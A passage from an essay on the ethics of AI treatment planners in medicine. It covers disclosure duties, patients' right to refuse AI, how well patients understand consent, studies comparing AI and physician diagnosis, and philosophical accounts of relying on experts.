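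These patients all came from one hospital, and nine in ten rated their past care as good or very good, so they may have been more relaxed about AI than other people. The tool was also hypothetical. But 12 of the 51 did not know whether AI had played a part in their own diagnosis, which supports Pruski's worry about leaving it to patients to ask.

Clinicians are often less supportive of a duty to disclose. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, ran three focus groups at the Texas Medical Center in Houston with 19 people, including clinicians, developers and administrators. The patient advocates and ethicists tended to think patients should be told about AI, especially when it contributes to a diagnosis or treatment plan. Physicians worried about overwhelming patients, and one expected that explaining AI tools would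 take up most of their time with patients. A bioinformatician asked whether surgeons would also need permission for each type of suture. Only two participants were patient advocates, so the study is better evidence of how professionals disagree than of what patients want.

Doctors elsewhere have been more favorable to openness. Weir, Stroud and colleagues interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors at an American academic health system for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* (2025). These doctors saw openness as important for keeping patients' trust. Both findings can be true, because a doctor can value openness and still resent having to announce every tool.

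Data like these can help a doctor guess what her patients would be surprised to learn later, but they can't settle what she owes them. In *Materiality and practicality* (2024), a reply to Hatherley, Pruski agrees that disclosure up front should not be mandatory but suggests that, in a democracy, most people wanting it might be reason enough to require it. Although that is a plausible case for passing a law, it doesn't show that a doctor who kept quiet before the law existed had wronged anyone.

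### Autonomy

Another argument starts from shared decision-making, the ideal that doctors contribute the medical evidence, patients contribute their preferences, and they decide together:

1. Clinicians must not undermine patients' ability to share in decisions about their care.
2. AI can undermine it, because its advice may rest on values the patient doesn't hold, and because the clinician may be unable to explain the advice.
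3. Telling patients about the AI protects them against this.
4. So clinicians must tell them.

Hatherley responds to the second premise by arguing that the AI only advises, and the cardiologist still discusses the options with the patient. Textbooks also favor some outcomes over others, he argues, and nobody expects doctors to disclose which textbooks they read. But he adds the condition that the clinician knows what values the system contains and engages responsibly with the patient. This assumes a lot, because a cardiologist who doesn't know whether the planner weights a stroke as twice or ten times as bad as a major bleed can't correct for that weighting.

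His objection to the third premise is stronger. If the cardiologist can't explain the planner's recommendation, disclosing that she used it doesn't help her explain it. If she can say only that the AI recommended the treatment, her fault is giving the planner too large a role, and she is at fault whether or not she discloses its use.

But patients can use the information in other ways. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound*, a 2026 review, argues that a patient who knows AI contributed to a scan is better placed to ask questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. A patient who learns that a planner worked from their medical record might ask whether the record includes a bleed that a hospital abroad treated ten years ago. This is a good reason to mention the planner, but it doesn't show that a cardiologist who didn't mention it wronged the patient.

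Ellertson and Sharp (2025), in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, warn that patients may see secrecy in health care as disrespectful or paternalistic. This fits a doctor who conceals the AI planner, but a doctor who doesn't mention it may simply think it unimportant. Pruski holds that doctors must at least answer truthfully when patients ask. He also describes a patient who knows that their dislike of AI is partly irrational and would rather have its benefits without hearing about it. However, the doctor can't learn of this preference without raising the subject.

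### The right to refuse AI

The argument from rights makes disclosure a means to something else:

1. Patients have a right to refuse the involvement of AI in their diagnosis and treatment planning.
2. They cannot use this right if they don't know that AI is involved.
3. So clinicians must tell them.

In 2020, the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed that patients have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. The weak form of this right covers only diagnosis or planning that AI performs entirely by itself, while the strong form covers any involvement of AI. Decision support always includes a clinician, so the argument for disclosing it depends on the strong form.

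Ploug and Holm's restatement of the right is slightly weaker than the strong form. Patients could insist that physicians alone make the diagnosis or plan the treatment, but they could not exclude AI equipment altogether. For example, a patient could refuse the AI planner's advice about anticoagulants and still have a scan on a machine that uses AI to sharpen the image. This partly answers Hatherley's objection that hospitals would have to keep a second set of scanners without AI.

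The authors defend the right to refuse chiefly as a political right, which lets people act on rational concerns about AI's future effects on society. Hatherley explains that their test requires a patient to be able to give a consistent account of how society might end up in an undesirable state, and that the account must fit the scientific evidence and the reasonable judgment of informed people. A patient might fear, for example, that a few companies will come to monopolize diagnosis. Hatherley objects that the same reasoning would justify rights that people don't have. People have had rational concerns about managed care, in which insurers control costs by influencing treatment, but those concerns have not given them a right to refuse it.

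*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right to refuse but not this basis for it, because someone would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. It bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. This is closer to how medicine treats other refusals, since a Jehovah's Witness doesn't have to show that an objection to blood transfusions fits the scientific evidence.

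Ploug and Holm also gave reasons that the comparison with managed care doesn't address, including the bias and opacity of AI systems and the physician's role in helping patients form and act on their own preferences.

Refusing an AI planner differs from refusing a transfusion because it restricts how the clinician thinks rather than what enters the patient's body. Temsah and colleagues accept that patients have strong claims over their bodies and health information, but consider patients' claims over a clinician's reasoning tools less clear. They suggest comparing the planner to a trainee who takes part in an operation. Patients have a recognized interest in knowing about the trainee, particularly one who affects how the operation goes.

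### A hospital where the alternative is worse

Suppose a hospital has an AI planner that reviews each new case of atrial fibrillation within an hour, and a cardiologist then sees the patient the same day. A cardiologist who works without the planner can see the patient in three weeks and makes somewhat more mistakes. A patient is told all this and still wants no AI involved in their care.

The weak right requires the hospital not to leave the decision to the planner, which is easy here because the same-day cardiologist can make it. If the hospital normally let the planner decide alone, adding a cardiologist would take time and might reduce accuracy, since she could overrule good advice. But the patient can accept the delay and the possible loss of accuracy on their own behalf, much as patients accept the risks of refusing treatment.

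The strong right requires the cardiologist to plan the treatment without the planner. In some hospitals she can do this by not opening the program, but in others she may not have that choice. A physician in the Houston focus groups couldn't think of a way for users to turn some models off, and asked whether a conscientious objector would then be unable to get care from her. If the planner's advice appears automatically in the patient's record, the cardiologist may have read it before the patient objects.

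Pruski quotes World Health Organization guidance that health services should not deny essential care to people who withhold consent to AI, but he doubts that hospitals can always guarantee this. English courts will not order doctors to give treatment that conflicts with their professional judgment, and if unaided diagnosis became clearly inferior, there might be no doctor willing to offer it. He compares the patient who refuses AI to someone who turns down the best available treatment and asks for bloodletting, or to someone who insists that laboratory staff analyze their blood by hand.

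The comparison with bloodletting is unfair to most refusals, because an unaided cardiologist can treat atrial fibrillation and bloodletting can't. The laboratory is a better comparison, since testing blood by hand works but costs too much to offer everyone who wants it. Cost is one of three limits that *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* sets on the right to refuse. The others are that honoring a refusal must not make a doctor cause unnecessary harm or give futile treatment, and must not deprive other patients of adequate care. In the imagined hospital, an appointment without the planner is worse but not futile. The effect on other patients is more troubling, because if cardiologists are scarce, each hour one works without the planner makes another patient wait.

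Santangelo and colleagues would respect a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, "without creating unjustified delay or inferior care". This hospital can't fully meet that standard, because its alternative is slower and less accurate. It can tell the patient about the wait and the extra errors and let them choose. Temsah and colleagues recommend first asking exactly what the patient objects to. If the patient worries that an outside company will receive their data, for instance, the hospital may be able to solve that without giving up the planner.

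The most defensible version of the strong right therefore entitles patients to have avoidable uses of AI switched off and to use any existing service without AI, accepting its waiting list. It does not require the hospital to create such a service. Saccà, Turrini and colleagues (2024), in *The ménage à trois of healthcare*, go further and want patients to have a choice about AI at every step of their care. They acknowledge that if one group refuses more often than others, it will be missing from the data, and later systems may become biased.

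Even the limited right gives patients a claim to know that AI is in use. But providers could use a notice at registration to tell patients this and invite them to object, so the argument from rights doesn't require the cardiologist to bring up the planner in every appointment.

### Preferring the AI to the doctor

Some patients will want AI involved in their care. Ploug and Holm see weaknesses in a right to refuse it. Refusing lets patients avoid a biased or inaccurate system without correcting the error, but it also deprives them of the system's benefits, and fewer people will be willing to give up those benefits as AI improves. They therefore propose a right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, which another, independent AI system could provide. They also sketch a right to be offered AI diagnosis where no one could explain the result as a physician would. They have not abandoned the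 right to refuse, and Holm (2024) still includes "human only" care among the rights patients need.

Suppose the patient trusts the planner more than the cardiologist. If the planner advises against the anticoagulant and the cardiologist recommends it, the patient can already refuse the drug and needs no new right. If the planner recommends it and the cardiologist won't prescribe it, a right to prefer the AI would have to override her judgment, and doctors generally don't have to provide treatment they think is wrong. The patient could reasonably ask for a second opinion, though. One psychiatrist interviewed by Weir and colleagues imagined a patient saying they agreed with the machine, and thought this would lead to a good discussion.

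A more modest claim is that patients have a right to see what the AI planner recommended. The burdens that limit the right to refuse hardly apply here, because the hospital has already run the planner and only has to show its output. Patients can ask for that output only if they know the planner exists, so disclosure is as useful to people who prefer AI as to those who want to avoid it.

### When the AI acts alone

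Hatherley's article doesn't cover a program that renews prescriptions without a clinician reading them, and several of his objections fail in that case. He compares AI advice to a textbook, but this program prescribes, which a textbook doesn't do. He relies on doctors to be suspicious of biased output and to notice values that don't suit the patient, and no doctor reviews these renewals. He also says nobody has found an aversion to professionals who use algorithms. Here the patient would be dealing with the algorithm itself, and experiments have found an aversion to that.

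Other objections still hold. Developers shouldn't release a poorly tested system and rely on a warning. Patients' preferences don't create duties by themselves, and patients can know that a program chose the drug without knowing why. If the program makes fewer mistakes than a doctor would, the argument from risk gives no special reason to mention the program.

A simpler argument for disclosure applies when the AI acts alone. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a patient who consents authorizes a professional to act. Most people who receive a prescription assume that a clinician chose it. With decision support, this assumption is true as long as the cardiologist really does decide, so she need not mislead anyone by not mentioning the planner. But if a program decides and the patient isn't told, the patient is mistaken about whose judgment they are authorizing. They also won't ask for a doctor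 if they think they already have one, which defeats the weak right to refuse.

The Council of Europe says that AI systems that interact directly with patients should identify themselves, and it treats disclosure by clinicians as a separate matter. Pruski also treats autonomous systems as an exception, because European data protection law may require explicit consent to them. He expects this requirement to seem odd if such systems become the standard of care, as asking for consent to use an automated blood analyzer would. But a prescribing program also interprets the results, which a blood analyzer leaves to a clinician.

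Systems that keep learning after their release create a further problem for Hatherley's position. He would rather fix risks before a system reaches patients than disclose them, but a system that is still learning when it treats patients may no longer be the version that passed the tests. Hospitals can monitor it, but they would have to do so for as long as they use it.

### How much to tell

Several authors would have doctors tell patients about some uses of AI but not all. Pruski thinks that the existing rules of consent are adequate and that AI needs no new model of consent. He thinks evaluation and regulation protect patients better than a longer consent process, because few patients know enough to question an AI system about its flaws. He considers it prudent for doctors to mention AI up front when it contributes substantially to a diagnosis or treatment, while AI is still unfamiliar.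 He expects the need to fade as AI becomes routine.

In the 2025 JAMA article that Stanford Health Policy describes, Mello, Char and Xu consider tools that work under human oversight. They would base the level of notice or consent on a tool's risk and the patient's real ability to opt out. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports their concern that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust.

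Patients can opt out of some AI tools more easily than others. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* contrasts a mental health chatbot, which a patient can decline to use before booking therapy, with automated sepsis warnings in a hospital's records, which neither patient nor clinician can usually avoid. It also argues that telling patients about such tools doesn't lower the standard of accuracy the tools must meet. This partly answers Hatherley's fear that hospitals will use disclosure to avoid blame, by claiming that patients who were told about a bad system accepted its mistakes. A patient who consents to surgery doesn't excuse the surgeon's negligence, and the same should apply to AI.

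If the duty to disclose depends on whether patients can opt out, a hospital could reduce what it owes them by making its AI impossible to switch off. A better test would be whether the hospital could reasonably have offered a choice. Notice may also be useful to patients who can't opt out. Participants in the Houston groups proposed telling patients about the AI without offering them a choice, and patients who know an AI is planning their treatment can still correct their record or go to another hospital.

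On most of these views, the cardiologist should mention the planner. Its advice directly affects a decision the patient has to make, a mistake could cause a stroke or a serious bleed, and the cardiologist could probably manage without it. Koliou and colleagues also want patients to hear about an individual risk estimate or AI-ranked options, but not about routine grammar editing of clinician-approved text. The Houston physician who expected to spend most of each visit explaining AI may be too pessimistic, since the cardiologist can say in a sentence or two that a program recommended the anticoagulant and that she has checked the recommendation and agrees. She can then answer any questions.

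## How much patients and doctors can understand of an AI's plan

If a patient asks why an AI program recommended an anticoagulant, the cardiologist may not know. And if the program is better than she is at choosing treatments, it isn't obvious what her agreement adds.

### Three knowledge gaps

The oldest knowledge gap is between patient and doctor. A cardiologist who prescribes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat knows how clots form and how often people bleed on the drug, and the patient usually doesn't. Doctors narrow this gap by explaining the treatment, but a patient can nod through a good explanation and still go home wrongly believing that the tablets will cure the condition.

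An AI system is opaque when the doctor cannot see how it reached its answer, and this threatens disclosure to the patient. A cardiologist who prefers one anticoagulant to another can explain why, for example that it puts less strain on weak kidneys. If an AI planner ranks the two drugs without giving reasons, she can tell the patient only the ranking.

Language models give reasons for their answers, often at length, but Koliou and colleagues warn that persuasive reasoning is not evidence that an answer is correct. They also want hospitals to keep prediction separate from explanation. A prediction model that researchers have tested on thousands of patients can estimate someone's risk of a stroke. A chatbot can explain that estimate, but it can also produce a number of its own that merely sounds right. A cardiologist who reads "4 percent a year" needs to know whether the figure came from the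 tested model or the chatbot.

The remaining gap, superior performance, arises when the system gets more cases right than the person checking it. This is a problem for the recommendation, which is supposed to contain a professional's judgment. If the cardiologist would make more mistakes than the AI planner, her endorsement gives the patient little evidence about whether the plan is right. The patient may also be relying on a judgment that the cardiologist was in no position to make when authorizing the treatment.

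Opacity and superior performance can occur separately. Cardiologists have long estimated the risk of stroke with a score that adds up points for age, high blood pressure, diabetes and a few other factors, and anyone can check the sum. If such a score predicted strokes better than experienced cardiologists did, it would still not be opaque. A badly trained neural network could be opaque and predict strokes worse than any of them. Making an AI planner more transparent would therefore help doctors follow its reasoning, but if the planner outperforms them, a doctor who can read every step may still be unable to tell that one is wrong.

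### What patients understand after ordinary consent

Patients often understand little of what they consent to, even when no AI is involved. Falagas, Korbila and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?*, reviewed studies of patients who had agreed to surgery or to take part in research. Patients had adequate overall understanding in only 6 of the 21 surgical studies that measured it, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14.

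*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies. About 76 percent of participants understood that they could leave the trial at any time. Sixty-seven percent understood the risks and side effects, and 64 percent knew that alternative treatment was available if they withdrew. Only 52 percent understood that their treatment would be chosen by chance (randomization). The figures had not improved over thirty years.

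People who join trials may differ from those who accept a prescription, and each study used its own questions. The choice of questions seems to affect the results a lot. Two thirds of participants apparently understood the risks, but only 55 percent could name one. Recognizing a true statement about bleeding on a questionnaire is easier than recalling it, and the patient with atrial fibrillation will need to recall it at home, perhaps after a fall.

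Many patients don't fully understand their surgeon's advice, so it would be unfair to reject an AI planner because patients don't fully understand its advice either. Still, these existing gaps in understanding don't justify adding new kinds. A patient who has forgotten what the cardiologist said about bleeding can call the clinic and ask, but the clinic may have nobody who can explain why the planner recommended one drug over another.

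Randomization will also matter to consent as researchers test AI planners in trials. A patient who doesn't understand that the assignment is random might think the clinic chose the planner, or the unaided doctor, as the better option for them.

### How far AI outperforms doctors

The clearest evidence of a performance gap between AI and physicians comes from diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses before settling on one. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent, compared with 47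 percent for physicians.

The reference materials were textbooks and internet searches, according to Park (2026), in a report for the South Korean outlet inews24. Physicians who worked without references got only 22 percent of the 304 very hard cases right. Looking things up therefore closed less than a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the AI.

The cases in *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, were simulations. The system under test gets a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case report, making up a realistic result if the report doesn't contain one. When the system gives its final diagnosis, another program scores it from 1 to 5 and counts a 4 or 5 as correct. The simulation doesn't include patients who forget symptoms or play them down, so it leaves out much of what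 makes taking a history difficult.

These figures have other limits as a measure of how much AI would improve anyone's care. The physicians were internists or general practitioners, and Park relays the news site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or whole teams handle such cases in real hospitals. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system in emergency and hospital care with real patients.

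Still, a gap this large would affect how useful a doctor's endorsement is. Suppose the AI and a physician with references make their mistakes independently. On the very hard cases, the AI alone would be right 53 percent of the time (0.83 × 0.64), and the physician alone 6 percent of the time (0.17 × 0.36). When only one of them was right, it would be the AI about nine times in ten, and about eight times in ten on the emergency cases. If they tend to get the same cases wrong, these proportions would be even higher. A physician who overruled the AI whenever she disagreed with it would lose far more correct diagnoses than she gained.

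The gap has opened quickly. *Generative AI in Medicine*, a December 2024 review by Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues, judged that generative models were not reliable enough to diagnose without a clinician's supervision. It cited a study in which a language model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 88 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for clinicians' lists. That study used different cases and a different test from Microsoft's, so the results can't be compared directly.

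It is less clear how this applies to the patient with atrial fibrillation. An electrocardiogram is usually enough to diagnose the condition, and the cardiologist is a specialist treating a common disease. The decision to take an anticoagulant also depends on how the patient weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding, which case reports don't include. Koliou and colleagues add that predicting what will happen to a patient does not identify the best treatment. A planner could predict strokes much better than the cardiologist and still be unable to estimate how much the drug would help this patient.

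### What people do with medical advice from AI

An AI planner with extensive medical knowledge still depends on the patient to give it the right information and understand its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant got two scenarios, and for each one chose a response and named the conditions behind the choice. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control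 group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

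Information was lost in both directions between users and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Across the whole experiment, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations. That was well below their rate when working alone, but about twice the rate at which users included one in their final answers. A model typically suggested about two conditions, about a third of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

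Small differences in wording could also change the advice substantially. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

An AI system planning treatment with an anticoagulant could easily miss a drug that the patient doesn't mention. A patient might not mention taking ibuprofen for a sore back, because it comes from a supermarket and doesn't feel like medicine. Ibuprofen makes bleeding on an anticoagulant more likely. The system's advice could therefore be wrong for the patient even if it was right given the information it had, and nothing in the advice would reveal the problem. Doctors can also lack this information, but they learn to ask patients what else they are taking.

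Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right response 57.3 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but their scores only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Scores on medical licensing questions were no better a guide. A developer who tests a planner only on exams or simulated patients will therefore probably overestimate how much real patients get from it, which is also a reason for caution about MAI-DxO's results.

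The experiment used paid volunteers who were not ill, so they had less reason to concentrate or panic than patients would. Its data come from August to October 2024, and the models it tested are now well out of date. Later models may ask better questions and give more consistent answers. The experiment is good evidence that people can fail to get information that a model has, but not of how often this happens with models from late 2026.

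Large studies from 2026 have begun to test how AI should question people. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people with real symptoms to one of five interview styles, ranging from a structured list of the questions doctors ask about any new symptom to a free-flowing conversation. The researchers collected 13,917 conversations. An interviewer that routinely asks about other medicines is more likely to learn that a patient takes ibuprofen.

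*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that offered 5,960 adults in the United States one of three chatbots on the Google Health App to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Two chatbots followed a structured plan, and the third had minimal instructions. Independent clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient's health, and about as safe as the others. People who used the structured chatbots were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. These results are encouraging, but feeling prepared is different from understanding a treatment, and the study compared the structured chatbots with another chatbot, not with having no AI.

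People with medical training seem to get much more from language models than people without it. In a randomized trial with 68 participants, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for students without one. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 percent of the students with the model got it right and none of the others did. The students probably knew which details to enter and which suggestions to take seriously. If so, the gap in medical knowledge between patients and doctors also limits what patients can get from AI.

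Patients are also poor judges of whether the advice is good. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Some were written by doctors on an online health platform and the rest by a language model. Physicians had sorted the AI's answers into accurate and inaccurate. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They found the inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers and said they would be inclined to follow the inaccurate advice.

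That experiment used an early model, and current models make fewer such mistakes. But *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), a small study, suggests that patients still have trouble judging answers. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written the way patients write them. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. Laypeople had more trouble understanding the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete. The laypeople were few, and mostly young and well educated, so the study can't settle much, but it gives some reason to doubt that patients will notice when a plan is poor.

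As models improve, they give inaccurate advice less often, but patients do not get better at spotting the errors that remain. Whether patients can still reasonably rely on the advice depends on how trustworthy the system is, not on how well they understand it.

### Whether AI can explain treatment better

AI might also help close the gap in understanding between patients and doctors, since it can spend as long as a patient needs and repeat explanations. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting a conversational AI take over part of the consent process before surgery. The paper compares this with current hospital practice rather than with an ideal conversation. Surgeons often delegate consent to junior doctors, who may have little time and may never have performed the operation. The paper concludes that a language model could serve patients much better than this in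 at least some situations.

A cardiologist with fifteen minutes can't answer every question about anticoagulants, but a chatbot could go through them all that evening. This improves consent only if the patient understands more as a result, and there is little evidence on this yet. Koliou and colleagues searched the surgical literature up to July 2026, and the only direct evidence they found on consent with language models came from simulations and analyses of documents. They found no trial in which a chatbot led the consent conversation with real surgical patients and researchers then measured what the patients understood.

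The closest evidence comes from a randomized study in the United Kingdom in which people judged a written scenario. Koliou and colleagues report that 87.6 percent of participants thought consent was valid when AI supported the conversation, but only 59.5 percent were satisfied with it. When the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon, more than 93 percent were satisfied. The wording was identical, so the quality of the explanation can't account for the difference. Patients' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot informs them as well as a doctor would.

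Researchers have done more work on consent documents. In one study in the same review, ChatGPT-3.5 described six procedures more completely and accurately than surgeons had, although neither version was as easy to read as guidelines recommend. In another, GPT-4 rewrote the consent forms of 15 academic medical centers and lowered the median reading level from grade 13.9 (college level) to grade 8.9. Five forms that the model wrote from scratch and professionals then reviewed averaged grade 6.7.

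Readability is easy to measure, but its importance can easily be overrated. When Korean researchers used a language model to edit material on liver surgery, the sentences got shorter and two readability scores improved, but reviewers thought the descriptions of risk had got worse. Similarly, changing "bleeding into the brain, which can be fatal" to "some bleeding may happen" could considerably improve the reading level of an anticoagulant leaflet while omitting the risk of death. None of the document studies that Koliou and colleagues review showed that patients understood more. The studies also tested models that are now two or more generations old. Today's models may write better forms, but those forms still have to be tested on people.

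Older digital tools have a much better record. One systematic review that Koliou and colleagues cite found that 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved comprehension. A review specific to surgery found better early comprehension in 21 of 30 studies, though the effects on what patients remembered later were less consistent. The tools worked best when patients had to use the information, for example by reviewing or explaining it. A chatbot could be built to require this, but most only answer what people ask.

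### Teach-back

In teach-back, the clinician asks patients to restate the plan in their own words, corrects any mistakes and asks again. The systematic review that covered the digital tools included three interventions that combined a conversation with teach-back or with testing and feedback, and all three improved comprehension.

Suppose the cardiologist uses teach-back and says, "I want to check that I explained this properly. How will you take these tablets, and what would make you ring us?" The patient replies that they will take one whenever their heart starts to flutter. A signature would not have revealed this mistake, which could lead to a stroke because the drug protects only people who take it regularly. The cardiologist explains again. This time the patient gets it right, but adds that they would keep taking ibuprofen for their back, which the cardiologist had not known.

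A patient can repeat an explanation without understanding it, so it helps to ask about a new situation. For example, a patient taking an anticoagulant could be asked, "What would you do if you fell off a ladder and hit your head but felt fine?" The right answer is to get medical help, because a bleed inside the skull can take time to cause symptoms.

Teach-back compares what the patient believes with what the clinician said, so it can't show whether the clinician was right. This limitation matters more when an AI runs the teach-back. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to double the next dose after a missed tablet, and the patient repeats this accurately, the chatbot may record a success. A clinician, or at least a checker that relies on a separately approved source, has to confirm that the explanation was correct.

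Teach-back also cannot close gaps in the doctor's understanding of the AI, because a patient can accurately restate a recommendation that nobody in the room can explain. Koliou and colleagues add that completing a teach-back exercise does not show that a patient is competent to decide or that the choice is voluntary. For example, a patient may describe a drug's effects flawlessly while under pressure from a daughter to take it.

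### Substantial understanding

How much the patient must understand depends on the standard used. Faden and Beauchamp require substantial rather than full understanding. The patient must grasp all the material facts about the decision but may miss many other relevant facts. The patient must also understand that they are giving permission, and for what.

This standard requires patients to understand what matters to their choice, however much or little else they know. A patient who knows a hundred facts about anticoagulants but doesn't realize they can cause serious bleeding doesn't meet it. Patients can meet it without having heard of clotting factors or being able to say what a neural network is, unless not knowing these things keeps them from understanding something that matters to the choice.

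Patients need numbers because "lowers your risk" could describe a large benefit or a trivial one. Koliou and colleagues recommend giving risks as plain counts over a set period, stating the uncertainty, and using the same outcomes for each option. The cardiologist might say that of 100 people like the patient, about 4 would have a stroke in the next year without the drug and 1 or 2 with it, while serious bleeds would go from about 1 to about 2. (These figures are illustrative.) The patient needn't remember the exact figures but should understand that most people would have neither a stroke nor a serious bleed, with or without the drug.

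To meet the standard, the patient in the anticoagulant example must grasp that:

- Atrial fibrillation can cause a stroke even in someone who feels fine.
- The drug makes a stroke less likely but doesn't rule it out or cure the irregular heartbeat, and it works only if they take it as prescribed.
- It can cause serious bleeding, occasionally fatal, and certain events, such as a blow to the head, mean they need help quickly.
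- They have other reasonable options, including no treatment, each with its own chances of stroke and bleeding.
- The drug may affect things they particularly care about. For the roofer, this includes what a fall from a ladder could now do.
- The recommendation is a judgment about people like them and could turn out badly for them even if it was sound.
- If a planner did much of the work, a program produced the recommendation, and the cardiologist either checked it in some way they can describe or did not.
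- Any known weakness in the planner that bears on their case, such as scant testing on people with kidney disease, makes the recommendation less certain.
- They are giving permission for this treatment, can refuse it, and can change their mind later.

The cardiologist can explain most of this without knowing how the planner works, because the facts about strokes and bleeding come from trials of the drug. The planner's opacity becomes a problem when its recommendation departs from what those trials and the usual guidelines suggest. If it recommends an unusually low dose and nobody can say why, the reason is probably material, but the patient can't be told it. The patient can still understand that the dose is unusual and that the reason is unknown, and then decide whether to take it anyway, ask for the usual dose, or wait until someone finds the reason.

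## When it is reasonable to rely on a plan one cannot check

A patient who accepts an unusual dose that nobody can explain is taking it on trust. To a lesser extent, so is a patient who accepts the usual dose, since hardly any patients read the trials behind a prescription. Such trust is often reasonable, but it can be foolish. Someone who takes an anticoagulant because a chatbot's answer sounded confident has a worse basis for authorizing it than someone whose cardiologist knows how well the AI planner has performed, even if both take the same tablet.

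### Relying on other people's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig believed many things without having the evidence for them, including a diagnosis of his own irregular heartbeat. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that such beliefs can be rational:

1. An expert can have good evidence for a claim that a layperson lacks and might not even understand.
2. The layperson can still have good reasons to think that the expert has done the necessary inquiry.
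3. Good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for a claim are themselves good reasons to believe it.
4. So the layperson can rationally believe the claim without having the evidence for it.

Anyone who denies this has to accept that a very large share of what people believe in any complex society is irrational, and that the problem gets worse as the society learns more. Hardwig concludes that laypeople should usually defer to experts, and that a patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up on the problem and make their own diagnosis. He makes an exception where the layperson has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues.

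The argument applies to facts about the treatment, such as how often people bleed on the drug, but not to how much a roofer would mind giving up ladders, because the cardiologist is no expert on that.

Hardwig also holds that a chain of deference has to end with someone who has the evidence. He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how the team had arrived at a given number, though presumably somebody did. If a cardiologist defers to an opaque AI planner, there may be nobody who knows why it chose this drug for this patient.

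A patient can reasonably rely on an AI planner when researchers have compared its recommendations with what happened to thousands of patients and found that its plans usually turn out well. The patient is then relying on those researchers, who have this evidence even if they can't explain any particular plan. If nobody has done the testing, nobody has such evidence for the patient to rely on, however confident everyone in the clinic feels.

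### What a patient can find out

Hardwig called this kind of reliance blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) objects that a novice can often gather evidence about whom to believe. He lists five sources: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Suppose the planner recommends an anticoagulant, the cardiologist advises against it, and the patient must decide which to believe.

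Arguments are the easiest evidence for a patient to get, but they are among the hardest to use because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. The patient can still notice whether the cardiologist answers every point in the planner's argument while the planner produces no answer to hers, which is some evidence that she knows more. Goldman gives much less weight to quick and smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much. Language models can produce them for almost any position, so smoothness is even weaker evidence about a planner.

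A second opinion from another chatbot takes a minute, but its value depends on whether the two systems would make the same mistakes. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem. Let H be the claim that the drug is right for this patient, and suppose that two advisers, X and Y, both endorse it. The patient should multiply the odds of H by:

[P(X endorses H, if H is true) ÷ P(X endorses H, if H is false)] × [P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that X does and H is false)]

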